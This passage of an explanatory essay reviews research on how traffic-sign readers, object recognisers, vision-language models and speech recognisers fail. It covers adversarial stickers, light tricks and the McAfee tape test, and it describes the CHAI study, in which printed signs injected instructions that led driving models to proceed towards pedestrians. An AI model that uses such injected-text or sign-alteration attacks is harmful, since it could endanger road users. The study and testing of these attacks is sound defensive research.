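In all of these tests, the researchers had cropped the picture to the sign by hand. A car has to find the sign first, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) thought this difference was crucial. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two ready-made detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as they found ordinary stop signs. They did worse on small signs, whether or not they had been altered.

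Lu's group gave several reasons. A sign cropped tightly and resized to a standard size looks much the same from 10 feet as from 40, so the drive-by videos tested the stickers under less variation than they seemed to. A detector draws its own box, which is seldom well centred and changes from frame to frame, so the pattern shifts around inside it. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction used at least 64 by 64 pixels, plus some of the surroundings. The group concluded that attacks on sign classifiers posed no particular threat, because applications need such classifiers only as part of a detector.

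Eykholt and colleagues partly addressed this by cropping the pictures more or less at random, while keeping most of the sign in view. The wrong answer chosen by the attackers became less common, at 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one, but the classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively. Loose cropping made the error less predictable without making the sign much easier to read, and a car that fails to recognize a stop sign is dangerous whatever it mistakes the sign for.

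Lu and colleagues had suspected that there might be no pattern that fools detectors, but they acknowledged that detectors might not be immune and claimed only that nobody had shown a working attack. Two months later, they presented one themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) described stop signs that Faster R-CNN misidentified as other objects. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt's group extended its own method with new posters and stickers. Some made a detector miss a stop sign, and others made it report stop signs that did not exist. The group conceded that its original alterations were too weak to fool detectors, so Lu's group had been right about those stickers.

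Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the stickers mattered much to an attacker. Designing them takes expertise, while anyone can put a bag over a stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over and some junctions lack signs they should have. This is a good argument about vandals, but it is weaker for someone who wants to affect only automated cars, since human drivers will notice and report a bagged sign but may ignore one with stickers.

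### Tests on cars from the showroom

Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine and Drexel University tested sign readers in commercial cars, rather than laboratory detectors, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not say which models they tested, only that the four were among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the four cars could read only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

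Wang's team tested attacks that hide a sign from commercial sign-reading systems. It chose three published methods that had already worked on networks they weren't designed to attack: one from Eykholt's group, one by Zhao and colleagues from 2019, and one by Jia and colleagues from 2022. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the methods with their advice and checked that they worked in the laboratory. Because the commercial systems are closed, the team designed the attack patterns on two publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the commercial systems.

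The researchers used each of three methods with each of two detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. They had five pairings of a car and a sign it could read, which made 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

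Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the same attacks were used on unfamiliar networks. Both successes were with stop signs on the same car, the one that could read both types of sign. One used the method from Eykholt's group, which had the lowest published success rate of the three on unfamiliar networks, at 18.9%. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial model.

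Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That looks generous, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands and the team tested one model from each of four. The tests also measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether a car would have braked. Even so, no test on this scale had backed the headlines about stickers and self-driving cars that had been appearing since 2017. The results are far less alarming than the laboratory ones, but they are not entirely reassuring, since anyone with the right pattern could have hidden a stop sign from one popular car every time.

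### Sign memory

One explanation for the low success rate is that the attackers had to guess what network they were attacking. Wang's team found another, which is that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. The team parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the cars still responded as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location, however long that took.

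This sign memory makes a sign much harder to hide. An attacker has to defeat the reader at every moment when it could store the sign, because one correct reading is enough. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of hiding the sign at each of m independent moments, then

chance of hiding it throughout = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Even an alteration that hides a sign at 90% of moments would hide it at every one of ten independent moments only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

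Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. A false sign needs to fool the reader only once, so if q₁, q₂ and so on are its chances at each moment,

chance of storing a false sign = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ)

A false sign that fools a car at 10% of moments has about a 65% chance of entering the car's memory over ten moments. This memory keeps the car from losing real signs, but it also makes the car more likely to retain false ones.

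Successive moments aren't really independent. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, which looks almost the same, so the true figure for the 90% alteration is likely to be somewhere between 35% and 90%. Wang and colleagues allowed for some of this by measuring success separately at different distances. They then estimated the number of moments as m = d / (v t), where d is the distance at which the reader can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. The results for attackers with full access to the network, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of values for t, were:

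| Attack method | Average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign | Estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The pattern from Eykholt's group shows how this happens. It hid the sign almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and one weak stretch is enough for the car to read the sign. But the calculation counts any reading before the car reaches the sign as a failed attack, however late. At 30 mph, hard braking takes roughly 13 metres, so a car that first reads a stop sign at 10 metres cannot stop in time. For stop signs at normal speeds, memory probably gives less protection than the table suggests.

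Some of the patterns that failed in the rooftop tests might also work better on a road, because the test car drove slowly. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than 4 at 30 mph. If storing a sign takes one second, the slow car gets about 22 chances to read it and the fast one about 4. An alteration that works on 90% of those chances would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% of the time at 30 mph.

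Memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures either. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the car that two patterns fooled had it. The commercial networks themselves must have been harder to fool with borrowed patterns, but they are closed, so nobody outside the companies knows why.

### Light, shadow and a strip of tape

Stickers are only one way to alter a sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews several others that leave nothing on the sign, or nothing a person would notice. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Others have used shadows. A method called GhostStripe uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see. Because many cameras record a picture row by row, the flicker leaves coloured stripes across the image.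 Another group made reflective patches that have no effect by day but light up in a car's headlights at night.

Gupta and Passerone conclude that altered signs can "easily deceive" the vision systems of autonomous vehicles. The rooftop tests don't support the word "easily", at least for patches on the cars that Wang's team tried. The tricks with light are more recent, and a laboratory experiment on a classifier leaves open the same questions as Eykholt's did. The sunlight and shadow results are also interesting because the sun and trees produce reflections and shadows without an attacker.

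In a well-known 2020 test, researchers at the security company McAfee changed how production cars behaved by sticking a short strip of black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in two older Teslas read the limit as 85, and the cruise control began to speed up. The tape works differently from Eykholt's stickers, because it makes the 3 look more like an 8 to people as well. Wang's tests covered signs that disappear, not signs that a car misreads as other signs. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of memory on a misreading would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the car uses its last reading of the speed limit; otherwise it uses its first, which it takes from furthest away.

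### Misreadings that nobody planned

Many real signs are already in poor condition. *ShapeShifter* includes ordinary photographs of stop signs that have graffiti or stickers on them, are in other languages, or are partly covered by the weather. A person would recognise every one as a stop sign, but the detector labelled them as something else. Chen's group chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often the detector makes this mistake.

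*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) described a Google system that wrote captions for photographs. In one odd, natural misreading, the system described a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. Marcus later used this as an example of how a generally impressive system can go badly wrong. On one standard test, which counts words shared with captions written by people, the system scored 59, compared with 25 for the previous best and about 69 for people.

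The system first turned the photograph into a feature vector with a convolutional network. It then gave that vector to a second network, which wrote the caption one word at a time. Its training maximised

log p(caption | image) = Σₜ log p(wordₜ | image, earlier words)

so each word depended on both the picture and the words already chosen. The second network received the picture only once, at the start, because the researchers had found that supplying it again at every word made the captions worse. Many small, brightly coloured shapes packed into a rectangle probably do produce a feature vector like that of a full refrigerator. Once "refrigerator" was in the sentence, food and drinks were likely words to follow it, whatever was in the photograph. The fluent details made the caption sound more certain, but they came from the language side of the system and were no extra evidence about the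 picture.

Production cars have a more mundane problem. They sometimes read a sign correctly but apply it where it doesn't belong. A camera on a motorway can pick up the lower limit on a parallel exit road. Lorries and coaches in parts of Europe carry round stickers showing their own maximum speed, and a car behind can mistake that number for the road's limit. Signs also appear in advertisements and, as Gilmer and colleagues note, on pedestrians' shirts. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by showing false speed limits on electronic displays, as Gupta and Passerone describe.

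These errors have become more important in Europe since July 2024, when the European Union began requiring every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance. This system works out the current limit from a camera, a map or both, and warns drivers who exceed it. Even if it reads 99% of signs correctly, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake on a journey that passes 50 signs. Wrong warnings annoy drivers who know the real limit, and drivers who get many of them may start to ignore the correct ones.

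A map can help with the exit road because it shows which limit applies to which carriageway, but it will be out of date at new roadworks. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found 13 that offer sign reading. For 12 of those, they found no mention of any source except the camera.

### Signs that tell a model what to do

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such a model can read signs its designers never thought of. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed words in the camera's view could control the model's decisions.

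One of their targets was DriveLM, a research system in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then outputs an action such as "brake". In the scenes they used, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car. Holding up a sign often failed. In one example, a sign that said "Proceed" had no effect, but the same word in slightly different colours made the model drive on. The team therefore searched for combinations of wording and appearance that worked across many pictures.

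| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, pictures not used in the search | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, pictures not used in the search | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |

The percentages are the share of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. GPT-4o gave it for 81.8% of the DriveLM pictures used in the search and almost the same share of new ones, so the signs had not simply been fitted to particular scenes. InternVL2.5, a smaller model with openly available weights, gave the unsafe answer for a third of the new pictures with no sign in them. For a driving system, this natural failure is worse than the 18 percentage points that the sign added.

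For the miniature car, the researchers placed a second small vehicle with a printed sign attached directly ahead, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign's words, "PROCEED ONWARD", as "suggesting it is safe to move forward." The signs also worked in Chinese and Spanish, which many bystanders in an English-speaking city could not read.

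Burbano and colleagues' tests favored the attacker, who could try out signs on the model beforehand and knew the instructions its operators had given it. The model's answer also determined the outcome by itself, with no separate system to detect obstacles. The study used two models that are now old, tested them on research systems and a miniature car, and did not show that any deployed car is vulnerable.

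Ignoring all written instructions would be unsafe, because road workers and police officers hold up signs that a car must obey. The Tesla that Marcus described failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign. A driving system needs to judge who is giving an instruction and whether obeying it would make the car hit someone.

### Recognising a sign and knowing what it means

The stickered stop sign fits the critics' account of similarity matching well. No one who knows what signs are for would take black and white rectangles as evidence of a speed limit, but the rectangles changed the network's features enough to change its answer. The pattern resembled a speed limit sign only by that one network's measure, which is why the detectors that Lu's group tried still recognized a stop sign. Those detectors may have matched patterns in the same way with different weights, and other patterns did fool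 them, so their success doesn't show that they understood signs any better.

McAfee's tape is a less clear case. The altered 3 does look most like an 8, so the match was reasonable. A person who misread it would probably still hesitate, because hardly any American road has an 85 mph limit and the surrounding traffic would be going half that speed. The car lacked a check on whether the answer made sense, and a better digit reader would add one only by accident.

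Better matching would not help with the exit road or the sticker on the coach, because the car already reads the number correctly. It also needs information from outside the sign, namely which road the post stands beside or that the circle is on the back of a vehicle. Classifiers like Eykholt's learn from pictures cropped to the sign, which leave that information out. Training on more of these pictures would make the classifier more accurate but would not teach it which signs to ignore.

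In the *CHAI* experiments, GPT-4o read the printed words, listed the obstacle and mentioned the possible collision, but gave the words too much weight. "Fuzzy associative matching" is therefore a poor description of the error, although the effect of a small change in colour suggests that some of the old brittleness remains. GPT-4o also followed the signs more often than InternVL2.5 did, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition.

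## Overturned vehicles and other unusual poses

Drivers nearly always see road signs upright and from the front. They see vehicles in many more positions, because vehicles turn at junctions, roll over in crashes and travel backwards behind tow trucks. When a truck falls on its side, its outline and visible surfaces change so much that a system that matches learned patterns may not recognize it, although a person still would.

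### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 detailed 3D models for their 2018 experiment and kept the best 30. About two-thirds were vehicles, and the rest were things that might turn up on a street, loosely defined to include a bald eagle and a pair of jeans. The team first checked that the Inception-v3 classifier could recognise the models by rendering each one upright from 36 ordinary viewpoints. The classifier was right 83.23% of the time, slightly more often than on real photographs, so poor graphics cannot explain its failures on unusual poses.

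A pose consists of six numbers. Three give the object's position, and three give its yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). A program chose each angle at random from the full circle, put the object's centre somewhere in the camera's view, and rendered the object against a plain greyish background. In this test, the median object got the right label only 3.09% of the time. Accuracy was low in bright, medium and dark lighting.

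The wrong answers covered 990 of the classifier's 1,000 categories. The classifier's confidence was typically 21% for wrong answers and 41% for right ones, so ignoring low-confidence answers would have removed many of the errors. However, the errors with at least 70% confidence still covered 797 categories.

The team also measured how small a change in pose could make the classifier mislabel an object it had labelled correctly. For each object, they took 100 correctly labelled poses and changed one pose parameter at a time to random values. A new yaw caused an error 69% of the time, a new pitch 83% and a new roll 81%. The smallest turns that caused an error were typically 10.31 degrees of yaw, 8.02 of pitch and 9.17 of roll.

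These angles were measured from random poses that the classifier happened to get right, many of which were probably already close to the limit of what it could handle. They therefore don't mean that a truck leaning by 8 degrees becomes unrecognisable. Later studies that started from upright objects found little trouble within 10 degrees.

### Why 3.09% is a poor guide to traffic

Most of the random poses show a vehicle upside down, standing on its nose or somewhere in between. Suppose a classifier recognised every vehicle within 20 degrees of level, both front to back and side to side, and no others. A random angle falls within that range one time in nine (40 of 360 degrees), so both angles do one time in 81. A vehicle flipped half a turn forwards and rolled half a turn sideways is upright again, which doubles the share to 2/81, or about 2.5%.

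A score of 3.09% is therefore roughly what we would expect from a classifier that got every ordinary pose right and every other pose wrong. Inception-v3 also did worse when the object was far from the camera, but the figure mostly reflects how many strange poses the test contained. The plain background also left out the road, which might have helped or misled the classifier.

However, strange poses do cause errors on real photographs. Alcorn's team collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and recreated them with the 3D models. The classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the recreations of photographs with odd poses, compared with about 55% of the recreations of ordinary-looking photographs. This suggests that the pose caused most of the errors on the odd photographs.

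### Other networks and extra training

Other networks had trouble with the same poses. The researchers took 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had got wrong with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%, though usually with a different wrong label. The team then tried YOLOv3, a detector that had learned from a different collection of photographs. It failed on an average of 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it could be expected to know. For large vehicles, the results were much worse than this average:

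| Object | YOLOv3 correct, ordinary upright views | YOLOv3 correct, poses that fooled Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 100% | 0.3% |
| Moving van | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trailer truck | 100% | 1.9% |
| Police van | 100% | 4.1% |
| Station wagon | 94.4% | 17.2% |
| Motor scooter | 100% | 28.4% |
| Umbrella | 97.2% | 67.2% |

YOLOv3 had to give the right label to count as correct, so the 75.5% figure doesn't separate mislabeled objects from undetected ones. That distinction matters more for safety than the label does, because a car that mistakes an overturned bus for some other large object can still brake for it, while a car that detects nothing may not.

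Training a network on unusual poses of some objects helps it recognize those objects, but very little of this carries over to others of the same class, such as a different bus. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on its usual photographs plus misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new 3D models from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

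This test comes close to distinguishing gaps in the data from missing knowledge of the world, and the result favours the critics. But it is weak evidence for their broader claim, because AlexNet was already old by then and, with only one 3D model of each kind of object, could have learned the details of one paint scheme instead of the shape of a bus. A fairer test would use hundreds of different buses and a modern network.

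### Real photographs and larger networks

In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues at MIT published ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs designed to avoid photographers' usual habits. They paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them how to turn each object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The pictures covered 313 kinds of object, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet. On those 113 kinds, leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

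ObjectNet consists of photographs of real objects, so it avoids the objection that rendered objects on plain backgrounds are artificial. But its photographs change the rotation, viewpoint and background together, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of pose alone. They also show household objects such as chairs and frying pans, not trucks. Ali Borji showed in 2020 that cropping the pictures to the object recovered part of the lost accuracy. By 2022, the best models trained on images and text scored above 80% on the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet.

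In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) isolated the effect of pose and tested 38 networks. They rendered 17 objects, including a fire engine, a garbage truck and a jeep, on two suitable backgrounds and one plain one, rotating each object around one axis at a time. When objects were more than 10 degrees from upright, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

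The network with the smallest drop, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images. Networks trained on more data generally did better, although those trained on 3.6 billion images did slightly worse than Noisy Student. The type of network made little difference. Noisy Student was also trained on rotated images. This made it very robust to rotation of the whole image but less robust to rotation of an object in three dimensions, because rotating a photograph does not show new sides of an object, such as the underside of a truck.

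Vehicles that have rolled onto their sides may be close to the worst case. All the networks were weakest when an object was rotated 90 degrees out of the image plane. The best ones also did worse when only the object was rotated, like a truck on its side on a level road, than when the background was rotated with it. Noisy Student, for example, labelled a tank at 90 degrees a shield.

Several oddities at once made things worse, roughly as if their effects were independent:

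chance of being right when turned and resized ≈ chance when turned × chance when resized

If a network is right 85% of the time on turned objects and 90% of the time on unusually small or large ones, multiplying the two rates predicts about 77% accuracy on objects that are both turned and unusual in size. The best network scored about 75% when Abbas and Deny turned objects around all three axes and also changed their size. A crash scene may add darkness, smoke and people standing in front of the vehicle, but nobody has shown that the same multiplication applies to those.

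The team also used about 10,000 frames of real objects that people had filmed while walking around them. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on a standard collection of similar objects, and four networks did nearly equally well on both. Walking around an object seldom gives a view of its underside, so this result is better evidence about unusual camera angles than about overturned vehicles.

### What people can do in a glance

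A driver's advantage over these networks may depend partly on having time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models the same pictures of 3D objects, some upright and some rotated. Each picture came with one correct name and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

Half of the 24 participants first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the other half for 150. Each picture was followed by half a second of coloured noise, which interrupts further processing in the brain. Later, all the participants saw the same pictures again for as long as they liked.

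| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

When people had 40 milliseconds to look at rotated objects, they recognized them about as well as the vision networks did. With unlimited time, they took two seconds on average and made almost no errors. The researchers suggest that people might use the extra time, for example, to gather more visual evidence or pass signals back and forth between brain areas. The vision networks do a fixed amount of computation in one pass, so a longer look at a still picture would not help them.

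The similar scores do not mean that a hurried person works like a network. If two viewers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency measures how much they agree beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

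Two viewers who each score 70% should both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures by chance. If they match on 79%, κ is 0.5. Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors were much more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who had 40 milliseconds to look. The networks called a hospital stretcher a matchstick, probably because its thin legs look like matches. The hurried people saw the stretcher's overall structure and mostly identified it correctly, but they confused a jellyfish with a lampshade. This difference supports the view that the older networks relied on local evidence.

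The choice of pictures somewhat biased the comparison against the networks, because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below people.

Gemini's results are harder to fit into the critics' account. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a percentage point of people with unlimited time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%. Ollikka's team speculated that such models might reconsider a picture in light of the two names offered, as people can, or that their training data were different. Google has not published enough detail to settle this. The results still show that a learned system can name objects in strange poses without explicit rules about geometry. They don't show how well Gemini would do without two names to choose from.

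### Orientation in newer vision-language models

A car often needs to know which way a vehicle is facing as well as what it is, because its direction helps to predict where it will go. Recent tests show that vision-language models are much worse at judging orientation than at naming things. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise and asked models to choose the correct angle. They first removed pictures that look much the same any way up, such as a table from above.

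| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |

The models could tell that a picture was on its side, but often couldn't tell whether it was rotated by 90 or 270 degrees. Training a smaller model on rotated photographs raised its score on upside-down pictures to around 80%. On sideways pictures, whenever its score rose for one of the two rotations, it fell for the other.

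A majority vote over rotated copies helped more. The researchers rotated each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked GPT-4o about every version, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took the most common result. Two of the four versions were always upright or upside down, which the model handled well. Its accuracy on pictures at 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. The procedure takes four times as much computation, and it only works because the possible angles are known in advance.

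Familiar content can hide the same weakness. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating one could produce the other. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5% of photograph pairs, but only on 68% to 76% of pairs of printed letters, handwritten letters and characters from many scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.67% on photographs and between 68% and 89% on the characters. The models probably solved many of the photograph pairs by noticing that both showed the same dog or guitar, without comparing the shapes. The letters and photographs were also rotated by different angles, so content may not explain the whole gap.

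Judging how far an object has turned is harder still. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used photographs of products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 could tell whether an object had turned 97.9% of the time. It correctly judged whether the turn was small, medium or large 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. When three open-weight models had to choose an exact angle, at least 91.8% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. They gave those answers even without the pictures, so the answers came largely from learned language patterns.

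A model that makes these errors may still partly represent how an object has turned but fail to use that information. The same researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers, and it judged small, medium and large turns better than the model's own answers did. When they gave this information back to the models as text, average scores across their eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

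Several other 2026 tests found similar limits:

- In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to give the direction and angle of 15-degree turns, and got only a turn to the right correct. When an object turned down, it answered "up" because it could see the top.
- In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, nine open-weight models had to predict what a string of characters would read after a half turn, and none scored above 6.14%. The failure persisted when the strings were typed as text, so eyesight was not the main problem.
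- In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna matched every scene when the viewpoint stayed the same and 31% when it changed, where guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39%, rising to 85% when the wrong options were less like the right one.

Models became much better at naming objects in unusual poses between 2018 and 2024, though the tests differ too much for a single measure of progress. Models from 2026 still judge orientation poorly. None of these newer tests measures whether a model can name a truck lying on its side, and most production cars do not drive with a general-purpose chatbot. Cars also have video, and some have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and so records an object's shape directly.

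### The overturned truck in Taiwan

On 1 June 2020, a box truck lay on its side across a freeway near Chiayi in Taiwan, with its roof facing the oncoming traffic. A traffic camera recorded a Tesla Model 3 driving into the roof. The car didn't swerve, and what looks like tyre smoke shortly before the impact suggests that it braked late. Nobody was seriously hurt. According to press reports, the driver told police that Autopilot was on, that he was travelling at about 110 km/h, and that he braked when he saw the truck. No log from the car appears to be public, so outsiders can't confirm that Autopilot was on or tell what the sensors registered.

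Many people concluded that the camera system did not recognise an overturned truck. This is plausible because the roof of a box truck is a large pale rectangle with no wheels, lights or number plate, and because YOLOv3 almost never recognised trailer trucks in the poses that fooled Inception-v3. But YOLOv3 is not Tesla's network, and those were not typical crash poses.

Others blamed the radar that Teslas had at the time. Radar is good at measuring how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. If the car travels at speed v and an object ahead moves the same way at speed u, at a small angle θ from straight ahead, the radar measures a closing speed of about

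(v − u) cos θ

When a car travels at 110 km/h, an overturned truck, a bridge and an overhead sign nearly straight ahead all approach it at about 31 metres per second, because all three are stationary. Automotive radars of that period measured height poorly, so they could not easily distinguish a truck on the road from a bridge above it. To avoid braking for every bridge, designers often made their systems discard radar returns from stationary objects, or give them little weight, unless the camera confirmed an obstacle.

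If that happened in Taiwan, the truck's pose may have mattered little. Tesla's manual warned that its cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 80 km/h, and in January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked upright on a freeway in Culver City, California. The two explanations could both be true, since a system that ignores stationary radar returns relies on the camera, which may be least reliable with an overturned truck. The Taiwan crash illustrates how dangerous an unrecognised obstacle could be, but it is poor evidence that pose caused the failure.

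The driver's part is clearer. Driver assistance left him responsible for spotting the truck and braking, and he did so too late. It was daylight and the road was straight enough for him to see the truck, so he would probably have recognised it within a second or two if he had been looking. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 61 metres in two seconds and needs roughly another 60 to stop under hard braking.

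### The towed pickup in Phoenix

A better-documented case involved driverless cars and a moving vehicle in an unusual orientation. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle, with the pickup partly in the centre turn lane and partly in a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was injured and the damage was minor.

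Waymo said in February 2024 that the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because its orientation persistently differed from the tow truck's. The error came from motion prediction, the part of a driving system that estimates where other road users will go. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars failed to see the pickup or mistook it for something else.

Waymo did not publish the details of its predictor, but a vehicle's heading is a very good cue to its path, because vehicles normally travel in the direction they are pointing or directly backwards. A towed vehicle can move at an angle to its heading for as long as the tow lasts. If a system predicts that a vehicle will move along its own axis, but it actually moves at 10 degrees to that axis, then after 20 metres the predicted position is about 3.5 metres to one side, which is nearly a full lane. The system could predict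 that the lane will be clear when the pickup is still in it.

The heading is like a shortcut in an image classifier. It correctly predicts where a vehicle will go in nearly all ordinary traffic, but a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck takes it. A person who sees that the two are connected can work this out without having seen a badly towed pickup before. The second collision also shows a risk that human drivers share to a lesser degree. Both cars ran the same software, so the error that caused the first crash could cause another minutes later.

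Shared software also made the correction quick, whereas human drivers cannot all learn from one collision in a month. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. It then filed a recall covering 444 vehicles, which formally recorded an update the cars already had. Waymo did not say how broadly the fix applied. The updated software may predict that anything under tow will follow the vehicle pulling it, or it may only make better predictions for pickups towed in roughly this way. Testing it on trailers, boats and cars towed at other angles would show which.

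## Errors in speech recognition

Many cars accept spoken commands, but speech recognition plays almost no part in steering them. It still provides a second test of the critics' account, because it applies similar networks to a different kind of input. If similarity matching explains the misread signs and the unrecognised trucks, it should also explain some speech recognition errors.

### How expected words override the sound

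Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, describe how DeepSpeech, a recogniser of the 2010s, turned slices of sound into text. For each of 50 slices a second, the network gave a probability to every letter, to a space, and to a "blank" that meant no new letter. A path picks one symbol per slice. To turn a path into text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Many paths lead to the same text, and their probabilities add up:

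P(text | sound) = Σ over paths ( p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ )

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the path's symbols in the n slices. Recognisers of this kind usually add a language model's estimate of how likely the words are, P(text), and look for the text with the highest

log P(text | sound) + λ log P(text)

where λ sets how much the expectation counts. Suppose the sound fits the place name "Humboldt" three times as well as "humble", but the language model rates "humble" 60 times as likely. With λ at 1, "humble" wins by 20 to 1, even if the speaker was perfectly clear. These ratios are invented, but the error is real. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, found that commercial systems regularly wrote "humble" or "humbled" for Humboldt, a county in California.

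Many newer recognisers combine the two parts. One is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). Its first network turns the sound into features, and its second writes the text piece by piece, using those features and what it has already written. The Google caption writer that mistook a parking sign for a refrigerator worked in much the same way. DeepSpeech could write at most one character per slice and could fill a silence with blanks. The length of Whisper's text is not tied to the length of the sound in this way, so the second network can keep writing after the speaker has stopped.

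### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

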